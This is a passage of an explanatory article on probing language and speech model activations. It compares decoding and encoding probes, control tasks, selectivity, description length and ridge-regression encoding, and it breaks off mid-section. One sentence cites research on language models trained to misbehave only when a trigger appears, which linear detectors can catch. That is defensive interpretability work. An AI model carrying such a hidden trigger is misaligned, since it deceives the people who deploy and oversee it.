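# Decoding concepts from activations versus predicting activations from concepts

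## The two directions and what it means to use a concept

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal numbers to find out whether they carry information about some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or a speaker's identity. The fit can run in either direction, predicting the property from the internal numbers or the internal numbers from the property. Researchers often want to know whether the network's output depends on the property, but neither kind of probe can show this.

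### Activations, concepts and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's, and the last layer's vectors determine the output. For a given input, the vector at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*, written X, and each number in it is the value of one *unit*. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied three language models. They took the activation at the last token of each text, from a layer slightly before the middle of the stack (layer 14 of 32 in a Llama model, for example). Each of these activations contains several thousand numbers.

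A *concept*, written Y, is a property of the input or situation that somebody has labelled without consulting the network. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the rule that assigns such labels a labelling function. If the labels came from the network, the researcher would be comparing the network with itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information, including those with no natural description in human terms. Researchers can't fit probes for concepts of that kind because they can't label them.

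*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines a probe as a supervised model (one that learns from examples with known answers) that finds the best mapping between X and Y within the limits the researcher sets on the mapping's form. Under this definition, the mapping can run in either direction.

### One example in both directions

Suppose a language model reads a few thousand restaurant reviews. For each review, a researcher stores the model's activation at the last token (X) and a label for whether the reviewer liked the restaurant (Y).

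A *decoding probe* takes the activation and predicts the label. It is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each unit's value by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "positive" if the total exceeds a threshold. The researcher picks the weights that work best on some of the reviews and measures accuracy on the rest. The probe estimates P(Y|X), the probability that a review is positive given its activation.

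The choice of test examples affects what a decoder's success shows. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe a classifier that separates brain responses to one picture of a cat from responses to one picture of a dog. It would succeed even on signals from the retina, because any two pictures differ in many ways that have nothing to do with animals. Only success on new cats and new dogs is evidence about the category. Similarly, a sentiment probe has to work on reviews it was not fitted to.

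An *encoding probe* takes the label and predicts the activation. For a single yes-or-no concept, the simplest version uses the mean activation over the positive reviews and the mean over the negative ones. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) include this kind of mean among their examples of encoding models in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. When a new review is positive, the probe predicts the positive mean, and its error is the difference between that mean and the actual activation. The target is now P(X|Y), the distribution of activations for a given label, although the averages capture only the centre of that distribution. With several concepts, such as sentiment, cuisine and length, a regression replaces the averages and predicts every unit's activation from all the labels together. The score is the share of the variation in the activations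 that the predictions capture.

Both probabilities come from one joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

So both probes fail if the activations contain no information about sentiment. If they do contain it, a flexible enough probe in either direction can detect it, given enough data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make this point about the brain, calling the direction "a technical issue" when the goal is only to show that a region contains some information.

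Decoding and encoding probes differ in how they treat variation in the activation that is unrelated to the concept. The vector for a restaurant review varies with sentiment, but also with the cuisine, the length of the text and the last few words. A decoding probe for sentiment can still do well, as long as some combination of units tracks sentiment cleanly. For an encoding probe given only the sentiment, all the other variation counts as unexplained. According to Ivanova and colleagues, decoders ignore all other sources of variance, while encoders measure how much of the variance a given set of features explains.

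### Readable, large, or used

There are three things one might want to know about sentiment in this network:

- Can it be read from the activation?
- How much of the activation does it account for?
- Does the output depend on it?

The answers can be very different, as a made-up example shows. A toy network reads the reviews and outputs the cuisine. At one layer, its activation has 100 uncorrelated units, each with a variance of 1. Unit 1 is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and there are equal numbers of each. The other 99 units are unrelated to sentiment, and the final layer computes the cuisine from those 99 alone.

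A decoding probe that thresholds unit 1 at zero identifies the sentiment correctly every time. An encoding probe given the sentiment predicts unit 1 perfectly but none of the other 99 units, so it explains 1% of the variance in the activations. If a researcher flips the sign of unit 1 while the network runs, the network still outputs the same cuisine, so its output does not depend on the sentiment.

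If we replace the final layer with one that outputs whether to recommend the restaurant based on unit 1 alone, flipping unit 1 reverses the output. Both probes still return exactly the same scores as before, because the activations and labels haven't changed. Neither probe has access to what happens after the activations, so no refinement of either could distinguish the two networks. Even a concept that fully determined 60 of the units, and so accounted for 60% of the variance, could have no weight in the final layer.

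Real networks also contain information that can be decoded but accounts for little of the variation in activations, or seems not to be used. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, tested a speech model after training it further to identify speakers. They could still decode which speech sound was being uttered from its top layers with non-trivial accuracy, though features describing the sounds accounted for a negligible part of the variation there. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looks at trials on which a language model gave a wrong answer. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of those trials, about 37 times the chance rate. This suggests that the model didn't use the information, but the correct value may still have influenced the output without determining it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic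 Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a parallel in the brain. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people go on to categorise it.

A network *uses* a concept, or relies on it, if changing the concept's representation while keeping everything else the same would change the network's output. A change in output when the review changes is not enough to show this. Rewriting a glowing review as a scathing one alters most of the words, and those words may affect the output by a route that doesn't involve the sentiment in this activation. Keeping everything else the same is also hard in practice, because an intervention (a deliberate change to the activations during a run) meant to change the sentiment may also change the representation of the cuisine.

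Whether a network uses a concept also depends on the task. Given the same review, a network might rely on sentiment when prompted for a star rating but not when prompted for the cuisine. Under Harding's "use criterion" (2023), a system represents a property only if it uses the information its activations carry about that property to perform the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation much less general. That is a fair objection about the word "represent", but it doesn't count against treating use as relative to a task.

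Researchers also use the word "represent" in different senses. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a pattern of brain activity represents something only if it serves to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Hu and colleagues use "represented" for information that is merely decodable and contrast it with information that enters the computation. A reader of both literatures can easily mistake evidence that information is decodable for evidence that it is used.

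### From brain imaging to neural networks

Both directions come from neuroscience. Ivanova and colleagues trace probing to work such as Cox and Savoy's 2003 study, which used functional MRI, a form of brain scan, to classify patterns of activity in the human visual cortex. In 2008, Mitchell and colleagues went in the other direction, predicting the brain activity associated with the meanings of nouns. Several groups applied the idea to artificial neural networks in 2016. Barez and colleagues cite two earlier papers, from 2015, and say the work flourished between 2016 and 2019.

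Research on artificial networks mostly adopted decoding. Ivanova and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the vast majority of probes for artificial networks were decoders. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) found encoding models "comparatively absent" from research on interpreting networks, and Shen and colleagues were still presenting the encoding probe as a new approach in 2026. The word "probe" may be part of the reason. Shen and colleagues point out that in language processing it was often defined as a classifier that predicts a property from activations.

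Neuroscientists also had a reason to care about encoding that applies less obviously to networks. A stimulus reaches the senses before brain activity follows, so a model that predicts activity from the stimulus runs in the same direction as the brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that such a model can therefore be a theory of what the brain computes, whereas a decoder that runs back to the stimulus "reveals the products, not the process". Researchers can already inspect every weight and computation in an artificial network, so they perhaps have less need for such a model. They can also manipulate a network far more precisely than a brain, as He and colleagues note, which makes it easier to test directly whether the network uses a concept.

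The terminology became inconsistent as it moved between fields. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call encoding the "forward" model, because it describes how the data arose, and decoding the "backward" model. Writers on networks tend to start from decoding. Shen and colleagues, for example, describe encoding as the "reverse" direction, which implies that decoding is the forward one. "Encoder" and "decoder" are also ambiguous, since in machine learning they name parts of a network. In a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into simpler features, the encoder takes in an activation and produces features, which is closer to the decoding direction. From here on, "decoding" means going from activation to concept, and "encoding" means going from concept to activation.

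### Which direction for which goal

Ivanova and colleagues argue that the choice of direction should follow from what the researcher is trying to learn. They set out five goals.

| Goal | What the researcher wants to know | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature predictability | Can any mapping, however complex, recover the concept? | Decoding |
| Comparing feature sets | Which of two sets of concepts is closer to what the activations contain? | Encoding |
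| Guiding causal interventions | Which units or patterns should an experiment alter? | Either |
| Feature usability | Could later parts of the network easily extract the concept? | Decoding |
| Emergent structure | Has the network arranged the concept in some simple form? | Either, though their examples all use decoding |

When testing only whether a concept can be predicted from activations, the probe can be arbitrarily powerful, but the result then gives little information about any particular layer. Later layers compute their activations from earlier ones, so whatever a probe can recover late in the network, a sufficiently powerful probe can recover earlier. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina", after the retina, which carries enough information to identify an object but doesn't recognise it.

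Encoding is better for comparing sets of concepts because two sets may be equally decodable even when one explains far more of the activation. If phonetic features predict the activations better than syntactic ones do, the layer is more a processor of sounds than of grammar. The comparison is only fair between similarly rich sets, because a list of every letter in every word would almost certainly predict the activations better than a list of syntactic labels, and the researcher would learn very little from that result.

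An encoding probe is suited to guiding an intervention when the concept strongly drives a few identifiable units, and a decoding probe when the concept is spread across a whole layer. The probe only helps choose where to intervene. The evidence about whether the network uses the concept comes from how the output changes afterwards. Even a clear effect doesn't show how the network uses the concept. For example, removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will harm the network's performance even if the network does its part-of-speech processing several layers later.

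In studies of emergent structure, the form of the mapping between activations and concepts is the finding. One of the first probing studies of neural networks showed that a linear classifier can separate object classes more easily in the deeper layers of an image model. A simple mapping that works is more interesting than a complex one, because nothing in a highly nonlinear network obviously requires the mapping to be simple.

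Usability is the goal most easily confused with use. Researchers with this goal build a decoding probe that imitates how the next stage of the network might extract the concept, and many restrict the probe to linear mappings for that reason. Ivanova and colleagues doubt that a linear probe is always a good imitation, because most layer-to-layer steps in language networks are nonlinear. But even a perfect imitation would show only that the next layer could extract the concept. In the cuisine version of the toy network above, the final layer could have extracted sentiment from a single unit but never did.

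## Decoding probes and the controls that test them

A decoding probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the network it was fitted to. Since 2019 researchers have proposed several controls for this, and they still disagree about what the controls measure.

### Training a linear decoding probe

Part-of-speech tagging is the standard example. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on the whole sentence. The labels came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

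The first step is to collect activations. Hewitt and Liang ran about 40,000 training sentences through ELMo and kept the first-layer vector for each word, along with the word's tag. ELMo's weights stay fixed from here on.

The second step is to fit the probe. A linear probe gives every tag k its own list of weights, a_k, with one weight per unit, and a constant b_k. It turns the weighted sums into probabilities:

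P(Y = k | X) = exp(a_k · X + b_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j · X + b_j)

Training adjusts the weights to make the correct tags as probable as possible.

The researcher then tests the probe on held-out data. Most studies hold out whole sentences, documents or questions, because two words from the same sentence have similar activations, and a random split by word would put many such near-duplicates in both the training and test sets.

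The last step is to compare the score with a baseline, and a weak baseline can make a poor probe look good. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained a probe on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, to predict from the preceding text whether a verb would be singular or plural. The probe reached about 93% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. But a rule based only on the last word before the verb gets 85%, so most of the apparent gain requires no grasp of the sentence's grammar. Barez and colleagues recommend routinely using another common baseline, the same probe fitted to a network with random, untrained weights.

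### Why a high score is ambiguous

Suppose the probe beats these baselines. There are still two ways in which its success could mislead.

One explanation for a probe's success is that the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For part-of-speech tagging, the probe would only need to recognise each word and memorise its usual tag. The probe would then have learned the mapping from words to tags from the researcher's labels, and the network would have contributed only the identity of each word.

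The other is that the probe reads a property that only correlates with the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. The correlation can also come from the experiment's design. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model's activations carry information about a route it is not going to take, and found that in an exploratory version of the test, a probe could identify the chosen route and work out the unchosen one by elimination.

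Sion then built matched pairs of worlds. The model's choice, the two unchosen candidates and the vectors representing those two candidates were the same in both worlds, but a different candidate led onward in each. A decoder with access only to the choice and the candidates must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. In this version decoding accuracy was 0.521, not significantly above chance (p = 0.18), although the positive controls had passed. Successful decoding in the earlier design is therefore weak evidence that the model has information about unchosen routes, though this result doesn't show that it has none.

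### Control tasks and selectivity

By 2019, researchers had been arguing about how powerful a probe should be. Some wanted linear probes because they thought the interesting question was what information is easily accessible. Others preferred a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, because a useful property might be stored nonlinearly. Hewitt and Liang proposed directly measuring how much a given probe can memorise.

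Their *control task* has the same inputs and the same possible answers as the real task, but arbitrary labels. For part of speech, they drew a tag at random for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag, whatever the context. "Run" might count as a determiner throughout the corpus. In symbols, if C(v) is the tag drawn for word v, the labels for a sentence x₁, …, x_T are

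C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T)

There is no rule to discover, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. On words that never appeared in training it can do no better than chance. *Selectivity* is the gap between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang did the same for a second task, finding each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. The control for this task assigns each word type one of three arbitrary rules: the word attaches to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last. The linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words is called a bilinear probe.

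| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical parent | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent | MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

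The larger MLP beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point at predicting parts of speech and by more than 21 points at predicting random tags, so almost all of its extra capacity went into memorising. It also beats the linear probe by about three points at predicting grammatical parents, but it fits random attachments slightly better than grammatical ones, so it is hard to credit that advantage to ELMo. Even the linear probe, the simplest in use, memorises enough to get 71% on random tags.

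Hewitt and Liang tried six ways to constrain the MLPs. Neither stopping training early nor dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular method, reliably helped. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked well for part of speech. So did training on fewer sentences, presumably because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than memorizing separate labels for thousands of words.

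Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe on both the part-of-speech task and the control task. They leave open which layer represents part of speech better.

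That explanation exposes a problem with the method. If the control score depends on how easily a probe can read word identity, it partly measures the activations, when it was supposed to measure only the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that trains no separate classifier and instead learns a prompt that gets the language model itself to output the tag. This probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't encode random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe alone. If that were right, the probe should be able to learn the control task from any activations.

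### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, went further and rejected the distinction on which control tasks rest. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating how much information the activations contain about the concept. The standard measure is mutual information:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the concept before anyone looks at the activation, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Computing H(Y|X) requires the true probabilities, which nobody has. A probe supplies its own estimated probabilities, Q(Y|X), and its average loss, H_Q(Y|X), exceeds the true uncertainty by exactly the amount by which its estimates are off:

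H_Q(Y|X) = H(Y|X) + average KL divergence between P(Y|X) and Q(Y|X)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. It follows that every probe gives a lower bound:

I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − H_Q(Y|X)

Suppose the tag has 3 bits of uncertainty, which a linear probe reduces to 0.6 and an MLP reduces to 0.4. The linear probe shows that the activation contains at least 2.4 bits about the tag, and the MLP raises this lower bound to 2.6, which is closer to the true amount. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or whether the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because there is no difference between the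 two in information terms.

Control tasks look odd from this point of view. Once the researcher has drawn the random tags, each word determines its tag. The activation identifies the word, so it also contains all the information about the tag.

The argument then turns on probing itself. The *data processing inequality* is a theorem stating that no function of X can contain more information about Y than X does:

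I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; c(X)) for any function c

A network's activations are a function of the input sentence S, so I(Y; X) can't exceed I(Y; S). No network's activations can therefore contain more information about parts of speech than the raw text. They also contain no less if every word in every context gets a distinct vector, because the sentence can then be recovered from the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since the possible vectors vastly outnumber the possible sentences. This result states "decoding from the retina" as a theorem. An unrestricted probe would get the same score on every layer as on the input and, by the same reasoning, on a network with random weights.

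Pimentel and colleagues offered a replacement for control tasks, which they call a *control function*. It strips something out of the activation, and the researcher measures how much information goes missing:

gain = I(Y; X) − I(Y; c(X))

They chose a function c that discards the context and keeps only the word. They tested BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, in eleven languages, and the estimated gain for part of speech was positive in only five. For grammatical relations it was positive in every language they analysed, but BERT contained at most 12% more information than the control. They took the part-of-speech result to show that probing for part of speech is not very informative, because most words are hardly ambiguous. A practical weakness of the method is that the gain is a difference between two estimates, each with its own error, so the estimated gain can be negative even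 though the true gain can't.

The mathematics is sound, and it shows that activations nearly always contain information about a concept that the text determines, so asking whether they do is uninteresting. Most people who fit probes want to know whether the network has put the concept into a form that is easy to read. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, writing that their result shows the need for a formal definition of "ease of extraction". Researchers have proposed two such definitions.

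### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. A good probe reduces this number because the sender only has to correct the probe's predictions. But the receiver needs the probe too, so the bits needed to convey it count towards the total.

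One way to count it is to send the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any help. Both sides then train the same probe on what they have so far, use it to encode the next block, retrain, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ Pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, Pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i, and the sum covers all the later blocks.

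Without a probe, 1,000 yes-or-no labels would take 1,000 bits to encode, or one bit each. At one layer, the probe predicts well after the first 100 examples, and each remaining label takes 0.2 bits, for a total of 100 + 900 × 0.2 = 280 bits. At another layer, the probe ends up equally accurate but learns more slowly. The first 100 labels again take one bit each, the next 400 take 0.8 bits each, and the last 500 take 0.2 bits each, for a total of 100 + 320 + 100 = 520 bits. Final accuracy would be the same at both layers, but the description length at the second would be almost twice as long.

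Voita and Titov's other version charges for the probe's weights explicitly:

L = average of −log₂ P(Y|X) + KL(β ‖ α)

α is a distribution over the weights that is fixed before training, and β is the distribution after training. The second term is larger when training has to specify the weights more precisely.

A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags has a long description length under either formula, even if it eventually gets them right. Voita and Titov checked this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, choosing an MLP with two hidden layers and the default settings that had produced low selectivity. The control task took far more bits than the real one, and they did not have to tune the probe's size to see the difference. This is a practical advantage, since Hewitt and Liang had found selective MLPs only by searching through settings. The measure depends on the amount of data and the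 type of probe, so a description length is informative only when compared with another computed the same way.

### Conditional probing

The other proposal came from Hewitt, Ethayarajh, Liang and Manning in 2021. They start from *usable information*, which replaces the uncertainty of an ideal observer with that of the best probe in a restricted family V, such as all linear probes:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average loss that any probe in V can achieve when predicting Y from X

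The data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. If a layer transforms its input so that a linear probe can read a property it couldn't read before, the information usable by linear probes increases, even though mutual information, the measure Pimentel and colleagues use, can't. Different layers can therefore get different scores, and the score reflects how the network has transformed its input.

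*Conditional probing* then measures what the activation adds to a baseline B:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

In practice, the researcher trains one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B and the activation together, then compares their losses on held-out data. If B is a vector that identifies the word without its context, the difference in loss measures what the layer contributes beyond word identity. The formula has the same form as Pimentel and colleagues' gain, but with a limit on the probe.

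Fitting separate probes to B and X and subtracting one score from the other can miss what X adds when the two contain different information. Suppose a probe on the baseline gets 90% of tags right, and a probe on a deep layer also gets 90% right but makes its mistakes on different words, because the layer has lost some word identity and gained some context. The difference between the scores is zero, but a probe with access to both would do better than 90%, and conditional probing would count that improvement. Hewitt and colleagues found that, conditional on word identity, part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

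Conditional probing also helps with correlated properties, which control tasks don't address. In Sion's exploratory design, for example, a probe working by elimination would still fail on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. Including the model's choice in B would have revealed the problem, but the researcher has to think of the rival explanation first. With encoding probes, researchers can handle correlated concepts similarly, by including them in the regression.

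### Controls on chain-of-thought activations

By 2026 researchers were adapting control tasks to data where word identity is not the main concern. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B work through 9,120 questions from 25 tasks step by step. They stored the activation at each generated token, then copied each one into a run where the same model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. About 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

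Mehrafarin and Konstas used a linear probe to predict the label from the activation. (The label comes from the network's own behaviour, so it isn't strictly a concept, but the same doubts about the probe apply.) They kept all of a question's activations in the same split of the data, because activations from one chain of reasoning resemble each other. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen recovering activation above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the probe averaged 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

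The probe could simply be detecting how far along the chain an activation is, because earlier positions recover the answer more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to test this. Their *origin control* gives every activation at a given position the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by identifying the position. Their *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes.

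| Model | Real labels (AUROC) | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The control probes beat chance, so position can be read from the activations and weakly predicts success, but it accounts for only a small part of the real probes' performance. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. The lowest value was only 0.042, for Qwen on questions about causal judgement. These figures are differences in AUROC, so a perfect probe compared with a control at chance would score 0.5, and they are not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's figures.

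This is a better use of the idea than randomising labels by word, because the control targets the shortcut the researchers had reason to fear. But it doesn't exclude every shortcut. Shuffling labels within a position also destroys any link between the label and the question's difficulty, so a probe that had only learned to recognise easy questions, whose chains contain more recovering activations, would still beat this control.

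### When a control task adds nothing

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) chose not to use control tasks in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They studied how language models count letters, using prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters did little better than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", and Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers almost evenly.

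Datta and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for each letter and tested it on words that had not appeared in training. They argue that a probe that memorised a count for each training word couldn't use those counts on the test words, so the concern behind control tasks doesn't arise. They add that a token's identity doesn't reveal its spelling, and that their probes are of the simplest kind.

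Their main argument is right, and it follows from Hewitt and Liang's construction, in which unseen words are unpredictable by design. On a split like this, the control score would be at chance, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. However, the argument has a gap for long words, which models split into several tokens. A token such as "tion" can occur in many words on both sides of the split, so a probe could learn how many times the letter occurs in each common token and add up the results. Datta and colleagues' separate test on single tokens avoids this problem because no token appeared on both sides of the split, and accuracy was even higher. A probe could also rely on correlates such as word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, but length alone is unlikely to explain scores this high.

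In the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B, the probes recovered the count from single tokens with over 90% accuracy. Probes on the last token of a word were over 80% accurate at most layers in all the models. The probes could still decode the correct count when the model went on to give the wrong answer. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B fell below 80%, so some of the information had not reached that position.

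To find out what happened to the rest, Datta and colleagues applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last two layers moved probability away from the correct count. The final layer's attention removed about 9 percentage points and its MLP about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the final MLP. They conclude that the models encode the count and then override it. The logit lens doesn't intervene on the model, so this evidence is suggestive. They found some further support by replacing individual components' activations with those from a different prompt. Doing this to one attention head in Qwen's final layer made the correct answer to that other prompt less likely.

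### Selectivity over the course of training

Wang and colleagues used selectivity on a much larger scale in their Pythia study. They fitted linear probes for 12 concepts at every layer of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points during training. The concepts ranged from word frequency and part of speech to named entities. For each real probe they also trained a control probe, following Hewitt and Liang.

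For many of the concepts, the control score hardly changed during training, so the selectivity curve was close to the raw score shifted down by a constant. The raw score alone would have led to much the same conclusion about when these concepts become decodable.

Where selectivity differed from the raw score, it was hard to interpret. For the five concepts based on word-sequence statistics, such as how often one word follows another, Wang and colleagues had split the data so that no sequence appeared in both the training and test sets. The control probe therefore did worse than predicting the average, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. For two grammatical concepts, the length of a word's link to its parent and its depth in the sentence's structure, selectivity was below zero at every point in training, even though the real probes improved steadily. These properties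 depend on context, whereas the control labels depend only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations. Negative selectivity here means that the control task was easier than the real one, so the network may still have learned something about both concepts.

Subtracting a control did help elsewhere in the study. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the training loss responds to changes along the directions a probe picks out. When they fitted part-of-speech probes with between a quarter and a sixty-fourth of the full data, the peak of this measure rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its normal value, only because the probes were worse. After they subtracted the same measure for the control probe, the peak stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its normal value.

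### What selectivity establishes

High selectivity is good evidence that a probe isn't succeeding by memorising a label for each word, or for each position if the control randomises labels by position. If the probe is also simple and the data split is sensible, high selectivity supports the claim that the activations carry the concept, or something closely correlated with it, in an accessible form. That is enough for someone who only wants a warning, because they don't need to know whether the model's behaviour depends on the direction the probe reads. For example, Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on language models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears, in which a linear detector picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

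A low probe score is weaker evidence that a network lacks a concept than a high score is that it has one, because a low score may result from the wrong labels or the wrong kind of probe. When researchers first tried to decode the board position from a network trained on Othello moves, linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly and nonlinear ones did well. Linear probes later succeeded when the labels were changed to "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move.

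Selectivity can't show whether the network uses the concept. Like the probe scores in the restaurant-review example, it depends only on activations and labels, so it would be the same whether or not the later layers used the concept. Real cases support this. The predictions of Wang and colleagues' Pythia models came closest to overall word frequencies early in training, at step 256 for the smaller model and step 128 for the larger. The predictions then moved away from those frequencies, but the frequencies stayed highly decodable. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that probes could recover properties a model didn't need for its task. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes a concept from the activations to see whether the output changes.

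## Encoding probes and how much of the activation a concept explains

wav2vec2 is a speech model that cuts a recording into short frames and computes an activation for each frame at every layer. Shen and colleagues fitted linear decoding probes to these activations. The probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone (the speech sound) with 70.3%, each at its best layer. This doesn't show that the activations have more to do with the speaker than with the sound, because the two tasks have different labels and differ in difficulty. An encoding probe puts both concepts on one scale by measuring how much of the same activation each one explains.

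### Fitting the probe

The researcher starts by listing concepts that might explain the activations and turning each into numbers. Shen and colleagues used five sets:

| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound wave, such as pitch and loudness |
| Phonetics | The probability of each phone at that moment, from a separate phone recogniser |
| Speaker | One column per speaker, with a 1 for the person talking and 0 for everyone else |
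| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's tree, depth of the whole tree, position in the sentence, sentence length |
| Lexicon | A 100-number fastText vector for the word, which is the same in every context |

For each frame, the researcher joins the sets into one long list of numbers, Y. The probe predicts every unit of the activation as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

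X̂ = W·Y + b

Shen and colleagues chose the weights by *ridge regression*, which minimises

Σ ‖X − X̂‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples. The first term is the squared error and the second penalises large weights. The penalty is there because ordinary regression is unstable when its inputs are correlated, as Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, explain. A small change in the data can then produce very different weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Shen and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 100,000, using cross-validation to pick the best.

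The probe's score is its *unexplained variance* on test examples:

UV = Σ ‖X − X̂‖² / Σ ‖X − X̄‖² = 1 − R²

where X̄ is the mean activation. A UV of 0 means perfect prediction, and a UV of 1 means that the probe does no better than predicting the mean every time. On new data a badly overfitted probe can even score above 1.

Next, the researcher drops one set, such as the speaker labels, and fits the regression again. The increase in UV is that set's own contribution:

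contribution = UV(without the set) − UV(with every set)

The refit is essential because it lets the remaining sets account for whatever they share with the dropped one. The increase then measures only what the dropped set explains and the other sets on the list cannot.

Shen and colleagues took their data from 100 hours of audiobook recordings. They sampled up to 15 frames from each utterance, for a total of about 230,000 frames. For the text models, they sampled about 180,000 tokens. They fitted the probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Repeating the sampling with ten other random seeds barely changed the scores.

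### Splitting the variance between overlapping concepts

Suppose that word identity alone explains 60% of the variance in a language model's activations, part of speech alone explains 25%, and the two together explain 62%. (These numbers are made up.) The 62 points then split into three parts:

- Word identity adds 62 − 25 = 37 points of its own.
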